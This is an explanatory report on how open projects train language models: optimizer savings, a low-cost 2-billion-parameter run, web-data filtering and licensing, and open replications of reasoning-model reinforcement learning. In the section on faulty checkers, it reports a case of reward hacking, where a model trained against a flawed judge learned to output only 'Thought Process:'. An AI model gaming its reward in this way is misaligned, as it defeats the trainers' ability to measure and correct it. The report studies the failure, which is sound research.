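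Developers later used Muon to train much larger models. METR lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models, among those trained with it, and Marin used it for a model with 535 billion parameters. Muon clearly works at that scale, but these examples do not show how much compute it saved. Measuring the savings would require training otherwise similar models with different optimizers and tuning each one properly.

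Many other speedrun gains are unlikely to carry over to large runs. A speedrun lasts about 1,450 steps, while a large run can take hundreds of thousands, so a change that only speeds up the early steps does little to shorten a large run. Methods that would help later in training can also fail in a speedrun. djdumpling and the other students tried several optimizers that average over long periods, and found that these needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up.

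How much a technique helps also depends on the size of the model. Jordan expects poor scaling from tricks that restrict what the network can do, such as logit softcapping, which limits how large the model's output scores can become. Faster arithmetic in the output layer helps small models more than large ones, because that layer makes up a much larger share of their work. METR also cites research that found the biggest historical gains in efficiency came from methods whose benefits grow with scale. Muon may be one of these methods.

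### A useful model for $6,900

Speedrun models are too weak for most practical uses. In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing showed that a small laboratory can train a 2-billion-parameter model with a few thousand dollars of compute. They trained the model, Puro-2B, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule in the first section, this takes 1.68 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the compute for the 7-billion-parameter example.

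Training used RTX 5090s, Nvidia cards for gaming PCs. It ran on 24 cards for 10.4 days and then on 96 for another 7.2 days, a total of 22,514 GPU-hours. At about $0.31 per GPU-hour, this cost $6,890.

Puro-2B averages 57.8 percent on 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 55.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and 60.7 for its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A version of Puro-2B that cost $4,370 to train scores slightly higher than Qwen2-1.5B. SmolLM3, a larger model, scores 65.9, but Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating its training would cost $719,000.

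They measured four main savings:

| Choice | Compared with | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | Rented H200s | 2.7 times as much peak compute per dollar |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | 25 percent fewer GPU-hours for the same quality |
| MuonH optimizer | Well-tuned Muon | 16 percent less compute for the same loss |
| Data order and averaging | Random order | 2.4 times lower cost for the same test score |

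The RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, has about a fifth of an H200's peak speed, but it cost the team only a thirteenth as much per hour as renting an H200. But at 16 bytes per parameter, a 2-billion-parameter model fills the card's 32 GB of memory before any activations are stored, so the team used pipeline parallelism to split each copy of the model across two cards, and later four. Nvidia's driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards. A modified driver raised the speed of one-way transfers from 31.5 to 56 GB a second, but Nvidia does not support such changes.

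Doing most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which OLMo-core also supports, made training 1.36 times faster. The loss was slightly worse, and offsetting that would take about 2 percent more compute, so the net speedup would be 1.34 times.

**MuonH** returns each weight matrix to its original overall size after every training step, so the learning rate directly sets the relative change in the matrix. With ordinary Muon, a matrix can grow or shrink during training, so the same learning rate can produce a large relative change at one point and a small one at another.

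In a test on a model with 170 million parameters, ordinary Muon finished with a loss of 3.073 and MuonH with 3.029. Ordinary Muon reached 3.030 when adjusted to make the same relative changes as MuonH. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the schedule of step sizes, which MuonH makes easier to control. Ordinary Muon was ahead early on, so a shorter test would have led to choosing the worse method.

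In the second phase, the team put the best-rated text from each source last. Near the end, they held the learning rate steady so that the model could still learn from this text, then averaged six checkpoints. This raised the average test score to 57.8, from 56.0 with randomly ordered data.

The figure of 2.4 comes from extending a curve. Luo and colleagues estimate that reaching the same score with random ordering would cost about $16,550, but they did not train such a model. Test questions may also have leaked into the later data, which would exaggerate the gain. An advantage of 1.2 points remained after both versions received the same fine-tuning on a broad set of examples, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

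The four savings cannot be multiplied to get a combined saving, because each is measured against its own baseline. The team also measured the MuonH and 8-bit gains in runs with 20 tokens per parameter, while Puro-2B was trained on 700.

### What the price leaves out

Luo and colleagues calculated the $0.31 an hour by spreading the cost of their hardware and electricity over five years, so it isn't a market price. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the rental of gaming cards, so a newcomer can't easily rent 96 of them at that rate. A laboratory that buys them gets the same hourly cost only if it keeps them busy for years. The run would cost about $19,000 on H200s at $4.00 an hour, the price the team found on a rental site, assuming the same utilisation.

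The price also covers only the two successful training phases. It leaves out:

- preparing the data and the small training runs that helped choose it
- failed runs and experiments with the recipe
- post-training and evaluation
- processors, storage and networking
- the work of the report's eleven authors

Trial runs and debugging would add about $4,000 to the cost of Puro-2B if they took the same proportion of extra GPU-hours as they did for SmolLM3. The data experiments also started from Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba had paid to pretrain.

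The $6,900 is therefore a fair estimate for a team that repeats the run with the published data and code on GPUs it already owns. A team that develops its own recipe needs a larger budget.

### Small models for research

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released five small, fully open models for researchers, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters (*Introducing Olmicro*). Ai2 designed them as a modern counterpart to Pythia, whose largest model does no better than chance on MMLU, a common knowledge test.

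Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. The largest takes about a week on 16 such servers, or 21,500 GPU-hours. That is close to Puro-2B's total, but a B300 is far faster and more expensive than an RTX 5090. The largest model trained on less than half as many tokens as SmolLM3 and scores almost the same on Ai2's tests, 56.5 compared with 56.7.

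The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can test a new method from partway through training without paying to repeat the earlier steps. The small models can also help predict the results of larger ones. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. All five models share one recipe, so this result does not show that a training method that works at 275 million parameters will still help at 2.7 billion.

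## Where do open projects get pretraining data?

Open projects get most of their pretraining data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived a large part of the web since 2007 and lets anyone download the copies. The archive holds about 10 petabytes and supplied roughly 60 percent of GPT-3's training data (Hall, 2026, *There is no posttraining data commons*). It does not cover the whole web, and filtering cannot recover a page the crawler never fetched (Paris, 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*).

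Few open projects clean the raw archive themselves. For the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Ai2 took 3.7 trillion of the 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a web dataset that another group had already cleaned. For Puro-2B, Luo and colleagues combined public datasets, removed duplicates from the web portion and mostly relied on quality labels that came with the data. Ai2 started from raw pages for its next model, and *Olmo 3* describes each step of the processing.

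### From web page to token

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in the training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 ended up in the training data.

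A program first extracts the readable text from each page's HTML and drops menus, advertisements and footers. Common Crawl offers text it has already extracted, but the quality is lower. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models that differed only in the program used to extract their training text. With Common Crawl's own text, the model scored 20.7 on CORE, a measure nanochat also uses, on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. With text extracted by a free program called Resiliparse, it scored 24.1. Extraction can also garble formulas, so Ai2 added FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages that Hugging Face had reprocessed to preserve the notation.

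A small classifier then predicts the language of each page. Ai2 kept only English pages, so the data is of little use for training a model in another language. These classifiers also make mistakes. When Ai2 processed academic PDFs, the first detector missed some papers in other languages, and a later filter removed them.

Simple rules remove much of the remaining junk. Ai2 blocked known spam and adult sites, then dropped pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or very repetitive. Such rules need little enough computing to run on billions of pages, but they are crude. For example, Ai2 removed any PDF with more than 20 percent numbers, which would exclude many useful statistical reports. Filters can also target private information or dangerous subjects. Ai2 used a language model to find PDFs with personal details and kept only those of a type meant for the public, so it could keep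 a conference paper with its authors' names but not a bank statement. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs.

Duplicates are common because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly and many sites copy each other. Ai2 compared a short code computed from each page's text to find exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the remaining pages. It then looked for near-copies, such as an article that appears on two sites with different headers. Finally, it searched inside documents for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, which accounted for 14 percent of the text. Removing duplicates saves compute but discards information about quality, because people tend to copy good pages more often than bad ones.

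Training data needs a separate search for test questions, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well from memory. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, deleted the matches and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model. It scored slightly higher than the original, rising from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions probably did not explain the original results. However, the search flagged many harmless passages, and this kind of text matching can miss reworded questions.

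Next, a classifier trained to tell examples of good text from ordinary web pages scores the quality of each remaining document. Ai2's examples of good text were mainly chatbot conversations, answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. A high score therefore means that a document resembles a helpful answer, and a good novel might score badly. Ai2 divided the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands, which gave 480 groups.

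To decide how much of each topic to use, Ai2 trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. It fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, then used it to search for the best mixture. The chosen mixture favoured science and software. When Ai2 gave more weight to mathematics or code tests, the method produced a different mixture. Within each topic, Ai2 dropped the worst text and repeated the best up to seven times. The final 5.9 trillion tokens were 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs and 7 percent code, with mathematics making up most of the rest.

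The last step, tokenising, removes no text. A tokeniser built mainly from English splits other languages into more pieces, so training on the same amount of text in those languages takes more compute. Token counts from projects with different tokenisers are only roughly comparable.

### How much filtering helps

Li and colleagues created DataComp-LM (DCLM) because researchers usually changed the model and the data together, so nobody could tell which had caused an improvement. In DCLM, the network, training code and settings stay fixed at each model size, and only the dataset changes. Everyone can draw on the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl.

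In one experiment, 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on text cleaned with the usual rules scored 27.5 on CORE. Adding a simple quality classifier raised the score to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was useful instead gave 28.6, and choosing pages by how many other pages linked to them lowered the score to 26.1.

The examples used to train the classifier mattered even more. The researchers compared several classifiers by training 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10 percent of pages ranked by each. With the same training compute, the model scored 35.7 when the classifier had been trained on Wikipedia and 41.0 when it had been trained on answers to instructions and Reddit explanations.

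Li and colleagues used the better classifier to build DCLM-Baseline and compared it with FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's selection of educational pages. After 140 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.1 on CORE when trained on DCLM-Baseline and 38.7 when trained on FineWeb-Edu. Doubling the number of tokens raised the FineWeb-Edu score only to 41.9. The two datasets differ in more than the final filter, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the classifier. CORE also contains many question-answering tests, which may give an advantage to data selected for resembling answers. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, was weaker at code and mathematics than at general language tasks, even though the researchers had added data for both.

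Better data may account for most of the recent progress in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public dataset and one open model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Recipes could matter more in larger runs than the ones they tested, the largest of which used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a quarter of what nanochat needs for a GPT-2-grade model.

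### The public corpora

| Corpus | Maker | Date | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | EleutherAI | 2020 | 300 billion |
| Dolma | Ai2 | February 2024 | 3 trillion |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| DCLM-Baseline | Li and colleagues | June 2024 | 3.8 trillion |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | 2024 | 6.3 trillion |
| Dolma 3 | Ai2 | 2025 | 9.3 trillion, reduced to a 5.9-trillion mixture |
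| Atlantic-CC | Liang | December 2026 | 17.1 trillion |

Several makers also released their tools. *OLMo* describes the toolkit behind the first *Dolma* (2024), which handles filtering, duplicate removal and mixing. Hugging Face built FineWeb with datatrove, a library that splits this work across many machines. Nvidia offers its methods in NeMo Curator, which can run them on GPUs. Ai2 wrote Duplodocus, a faster tool for finding duplicates, for Dolma 3.

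Dataset sizes do not rise steadily, because dataset makers have to choose between quality and quantity. DCLM-Baseline keeps so little of the web that a training run of 18 trillion tokens would have to go through it almost five times. Nvidia kept much more of the web and used language models to rewrite part of it.

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) reports a way to get more text without lowering its quality. A language model receives a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data, then either produces clean text or rejects the page. From the same part of Common Crawl, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also predicted test text with up to 12.9 percent lower error after training on it. Running a large model on every web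 page would cost too much, so three small models were trained to imitate its decisions. Their decisions matched the large model's on 94.6 percent of pages. The resulting dataset is called Atlantic-CC.

### Datakit

A new project can start from these corpora but still has to combine them. Marin, the open project that began at Stanford, combines them with a pipeline called Datakit, which *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) described in September. Datakit starts with 152 open datasets that contain 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Recent open-weight models have trained on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, so the public supply is now large enough for a run of that size.

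Datakit converts all the datasets to one format, then searches the whole collection for duplicates, because many datasets come from the same Common Crawl pages. This step removed 2.33 billion documents, or 2.13 trillion tokens. Even a dataset's official training portion can contain test questions from another benchmark. Datakit then deleted every document that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark answer, another 13.66 billion tokens in total.

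These figures leave about 23.1 trillion tokens. Duplicates made up only 8 percent of the tokens and 12 percent of the documents. This low share is plausible because several of the largest datasets had already been deduplicated. A caption in Held's post says that Datakit "removes most tokens during deduplication", which fits these figures if it means that most of the removed tokens were duplicates, not that most of the tokens were removed.

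Datakit next sorts the documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which gives 200 groups. It sets the quality thresholds separately for prose, code and mathematics, because the signs of quality differ between them. To choose how often to sample from each group, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures (a diagram in the post shows 872 of them). The team then fitted a formula to the models' test results to predict which mixture would work best, as Ai2 did.

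The data mixture can change during a run. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks an update to the mixture partway through.

Marin's code records the exact version of each dataset and downloads it from the original source, so Marin does not redistribute the data. If an author withdraws a dataset, or a programmer asks Hugging Face to remove code from its Stack v3 collection, anyone who runs Datakit afterward will not receive that material. This respects the creators' wishes, but nobody can then rebuild exactly the same corpus.

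The number 152 also makes the supply look more diverse than it is. Most of the tokens come from a few datasets by Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and HPLT, a European research project. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) reports that the HPLT data comes from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. An earlier 32-billion-parameter model from Marin depended even more on a single supplier, with 97 percent of its pretraining mixture coming from Nemotron-CC. If these organisations stopped publishing, projects could keep using the existing copies but would have to process newer pages themselves, which is expensive.

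### Copyright and openly licensed text

Marin accepts datasets whose creators have released them under a permissive licence or explicitly allowed model training. But the creator of a web dataset usually does not own the pages in it, and most of those pages are under copyright. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, reports that, as a result, dataset makers have had to remove content, licences are often unclear, and some site owners now try to keep crawlers out. The Pile, for example, included Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books, many under copyright. The host took Books3 offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group.

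Open projects are more exposed to such complaints than closed ones because anyone can search a published dataset for their own work.

Some groups train only on public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), from EleutherAI and its partners, contains 8 terabytes of it. The group trained two 7-billion-parameter models, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had used similar amounts of compute. But those Llama models date from 2023. Li and colleagues matched Llama 2's CORE score almost exactly with 280 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, about a seventh as many as Llama 2 used. The two groups used different tests, but a developer who avoids unlicensed text seems to need several times as much compute to train a similar model.

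Common Corpus is larger, with 2 trillion tokens in many languages. It includes digitised cultural heritage and scientific papers, which differ from everyday writing. Sentences averaged 38.7 tokens in the sample *Under the Influence* (2026) used for an experiment, compared with 24.3 in Wikipedia. Adding openly licensed instructions and answers can partly make up for what such collections lack. *It's All Training* cites research in which this closed the gap with web-trained models, though only small models were compared.

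For languages other than English, the supply of pretraining data can be very small. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose corpus has about 20.1 billion tokens, just enough for a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Every source has an open licence or is in the public domain. But 73 percent of the text comes from a general web corpus, and its licence may not cover the rights of the people who wrote the pages.

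### Text written by other models

Developers can also have a language model write new training text, often by rewriting existing pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers. About 30 percent of the mixture for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model came from the synthetic parts of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. But when Ai2 tested five types of Nvidia's synthetic text, only the question-and-answer pairs improved on ordinary web pages.

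Ai2 nevertheless used synthetic text for more than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage that follows the main pretraining run and concentrates on selected material. For one dataset, a model wrote 100 variations on each of 7,500 problems from the training portion of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. In a trial, adding this text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Some of that gain may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics, since the new problems closely resemble the test.

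Text generated by a model can be subject to restrictions in that model's licence. Ai2 wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of rewritten mathematical pages, but its creators had generated it with Meta's Llama, whose licence places conditions on the output. Ai2 therefore gave the same instructions to Alibaba's Qwen3, which has a more permissive licence. In a trial, the new version raised scores on MATH by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. A similar replacement for a code dataset at first added only 5.0 points on a programming test, while the original had added 10.3, and Ai2 needed more than twice as much of the new text to beat that.

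Even a fully open model can depend on closed ones. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9 percent of the midtraining mixture. A much smaller part came from Google's Gemini. Anyone can download this text, but nobody can generate it again in the same way once the companies retire those models. Closed providers also commonly forbid customers from using the output to develop competing models. Researchers can avoid the retirement problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight model such as Qwen3. But Alibaba has not published Qwen3's training data, so nobody can fully check whether the model's output includes copyrighted passages or benchmark questions it memorised.

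*It's All Training* describes SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes many questions about each passage, randomly varying the language, difficulty and type of user. Another writes an answer and the reasoning behind it, using the passage and a related one. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer, so that a model trained on them does not learn to answer everything confidently.

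The researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same compute, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. They gave the Wikipedia and PDF models a short post-training stage, because neither could answer multiple-choice questions without it. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. But it did badly on tests that need broad knowledge of the web, and the comparison did not include a strong general web corpus such as DCLM-Baseline. SYNTH also contains knowledge from outside Wikipedia, because a leading language model wrote the examples that taught the two writing models their tasks, and the question writer is an adapted version of Google's Gemma 3. The cost of training the SYNTH model therefore leaves out the much larger cost of training the models that helped write its data.

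Repeatedly training models on other models' output can also cause model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasing gradually disappear. Microsoft's early Phi models relied heavily on synthetic textbooks, and later versions brought back selected web pages. SYNTH's developers try to prevent collapse by tying every question about facts to a real passage and by varying the tasks. When they gave one large model a rotating set of instructions, its questions soon became too similar, so they trained a separate model to write the questions.

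## How was reasoning-model training reproduced in the open?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and published little about its training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a report on the method. DeepSeek did not release the training code or data, so other groups tried to rebuild them. A university team had the basic algorithm working within days. Researchers took longer to find out how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the models these groups had started with.

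### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Ai2 had already published a version of the method in November 2024 as part of Tülu 3, a recipe for post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), according to Lambert (2026) in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*. Ai2 first fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied RLVR.

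Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots scored answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR uses a program instead. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs tests. A training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
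3. The framework compares each reward with the others in the group to calculate the answer's "advantage".
4. The optimizer makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next batch of questions.

Many open projects calculate the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

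**advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards**

If the model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

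An older method, PPO, trains another network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well each answer will score. GRPO instead uses the mean score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves a lot of memory. But the mean is a useful guide only if the group is large enough, so GRPO typically needs more answers per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek generated 64 answers per question.

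GRPO also limits how much training can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set range in one update, and a separate penalty grows as the model diverges from an earlier version of itself. In DeepSeek's first test, with about 144,000 questions, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. That run used a learned reward model, whereas R1 combined GRPO with rewards computed by a program.

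In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a model reaches the right answer through a faulty argument, training reinforces the argument too.

### When the checker is wrong

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in these programs. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly fail by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. In the example above, if the checker rejected one of the two right answers, that answer's advantage would fall from +1.73 to −0.38, and training would make the model less likely to produce it.

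Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning down. In theory, the speed is roughly proportional to

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so its *J* was about 0.50.

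Errors that the model can learn to trigger do much more damage. Some language-model judges approve an answer just because it begins like reasoning. When researchers trained a model against one of these judges, 94 percent of its outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Open projects that started with mathematics had an advantage because a model cannot easily exploit an answer key in this way.

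### Generating and training at the same time

A reinforcement learning framework has to produce its own training text, unlike a pretraining framework, which reads existing text. *Open-source LLM training is a mess. Here is how it all works*, by an engineer at Baseten, a company that trains and runs models for customers, describes the usual arrangement. An inference engine, software built to run a model quickly, generates the answers. A checker scores them, a training program updates the weights, and the framework sends the new weights back to the engine. Generating answers takes most of the time.

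The framework has to move weights from the training program to the engine often. With a 7-billion-parameter model, every copy of the engine needs 14 GB of new weights after each update. If the engine and the training program divide the model among GPUs differently, the framework also has to rearrange the weights each time.

Answers also take very different amounts of time. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft's timings for a million attempts from one day of a large run. The median was 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where a typical attempt had 249 turns. If training waits for the slowest answer in a batch, many GPUs sit idle. An asynchronous framework keeps generating while it trains, but some answers then come from an older version of the model. GRPO can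 partly correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the old and new versions, though the correction becomes less reliable as the versions become more different.

Agents add another difficulty because they change the files or websites they work with. Eight attempts at one task need eight identical copies of the starting state, isolated from each other and from the rest of the cluster. The framework also has to distinguish a crashed environment from a wrong answer, or the model will learn from the crash.

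| Framework | Main developer | Generates with | Trains with | Where the two jobs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | vLLM | Hugging Face libraries, DeepSpeed | On the same GPUs, or with generation on a separate server |
| OpenRLHF | Open-source community | vLLM | DeepSpeed | On shared or separate GPUs, assigned by a scheduler called Ray |
| verl | ByteDance | vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM | PyTorch sharding or Megatron | Usually on the same GPUs, which switch between the jobs |
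| SkyRL | University of California, Berkeley | Mainly vLLM | PyTorch sharding or Megatron | On shared or separate GPUs |
| slime | Z.ai and Tsinghua University | SGLang | Megatron | On shared or separate GPUs |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | vLLM | PyTorch sharding | On separate GPUs, asynchronously |

TRL is the easiest place to start. It can run the inference engine inside the training program on a single eight-GPU server. verl supports many more combinations of hardware and software, which gives a team more to test, and Baseten's engineer has used it only with vLLM. prime-rl has its own implementations of the models it trains, which makes them easier to change but creates more chances for bugs.

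For training agents, SkyRL and prime-rl come with libraries for building environments, while slime lets users plug in their own program for generating attempts. TRL leaves more of this work to the user. Hugging Face's *Open R1*, which is built on TRL, sends model-written code to outside companies that run it in isolation. Those companies limit the number of requests, so Hugging Face added a router that lets several training jobs share one connection.

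### The replications

| Date | Project | Starting model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | TinyZero, Berkeley | Qwen2.5-3B | Learned the Countdown number puzzle for under $30 |
| February 2025 | DeepScaleR, Berkeley | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.1 percent on AIME 2024, up from 28.8, for about $4,500 |
| March 2025 | DAPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 percent on AIME 2024 |
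| May 2025 | Open R1, first step, Hugging Face | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.7 percent on AIME 2024 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year across two exams. All four projects used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family or one derived from it.

TinyZero showed that the approach behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero worked on a small model and a narrow task, at a cost a student could afford. In R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on example answers. TinyZero's small model learned to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Jiayi Pan, the doctoral student who led the work, described it as reproducing R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The press overstated the result. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot.

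DeepScaleR saved compute by training on short answers first and raising the length limit in stages. But it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason by fine-tuning it on R1's output.

*DAPO* (2025) came closest to reproducing DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at a serious scale. DeepSeek had applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO beat the resulting model's AIME score with half as many training steps. The team released its dataset and code, which it built on verl, and described four changes to GRPO that it had found necessary. One change discards any question whose answers all get the same reward, since these questions provide no training signal.

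Open R1 was the most ambitious project. Hugging Face planned to copy the small models that DeepSeek had made from R1's output, then rebuild the R1-Zero training, and finally reproduce the whole process from a pretrained model to a finished reasoner. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) describes the dataset of 220,000 mathematics solutions that it had by February, two weeks in. The project declared the first step complete in May, but its page doesn't mark the other two as finished.

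The first step used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's answers. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 R1 solutions that the team had checked. The resulting model scored 52.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 89.0 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 93.5. The AIME difference is too small to mean much. In a separate test of DeepSeek's model, Hugging Face got 50.8 percent where DeepSeek had reported 55.5, and it attributed such gaps to the small number of problems and the number of answers sampled for each. The recipe works, but it depends on solutions written by R1.

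### Random rewards

In June 2025 a result from the University of Washington and Ai2 cast doubt on much of this work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the checker with random rewards, giving each answer a 50 percent chance of a reward whether or not it was right. After 300 steps, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4 to 70.8. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect answer key raised it by 24.1.

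Llama and OLMo 2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards, and OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code to work through mathematics problems, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 percent of the time when it did this and 28.0 percent when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65 percent to over 90, even with random rewards. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, concludes that much of what RLVR does to these models is make them use this existing skill more often.

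Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can raise a model's test scores. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. Alternatively, the test problems may have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which models received the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new test that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

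*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training data doesn't appear among Qwen's listed sources, and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. The effect may not be limited to Qwen. For *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo 2 model strings of random tokens in place of questions and rewarded it at random. The outcome depended heavily on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same contrast appeared in Qwen and Llama models. The prompt can apparently draw out a useful behaviour that random updates then happen to strengthen.

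For the 2025 replications, the comparisons between models are more reliable than the size of the gains. DAPO and DeepSeek's run started from the same pretrained model, so any leaked test questions would have helped both. The same is true of Open R1 and the DeepSeek model it copied. TinyZero's result is also fairly safe from leaks, because a program can generate unlimited new Countdown puzzles. But the other three projects reported scores on AIME 2024, whose problems were public before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the model may have seen them in training. On that test, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the training data of every model in the experiment, random and other faulty rewards produced little or no gain, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

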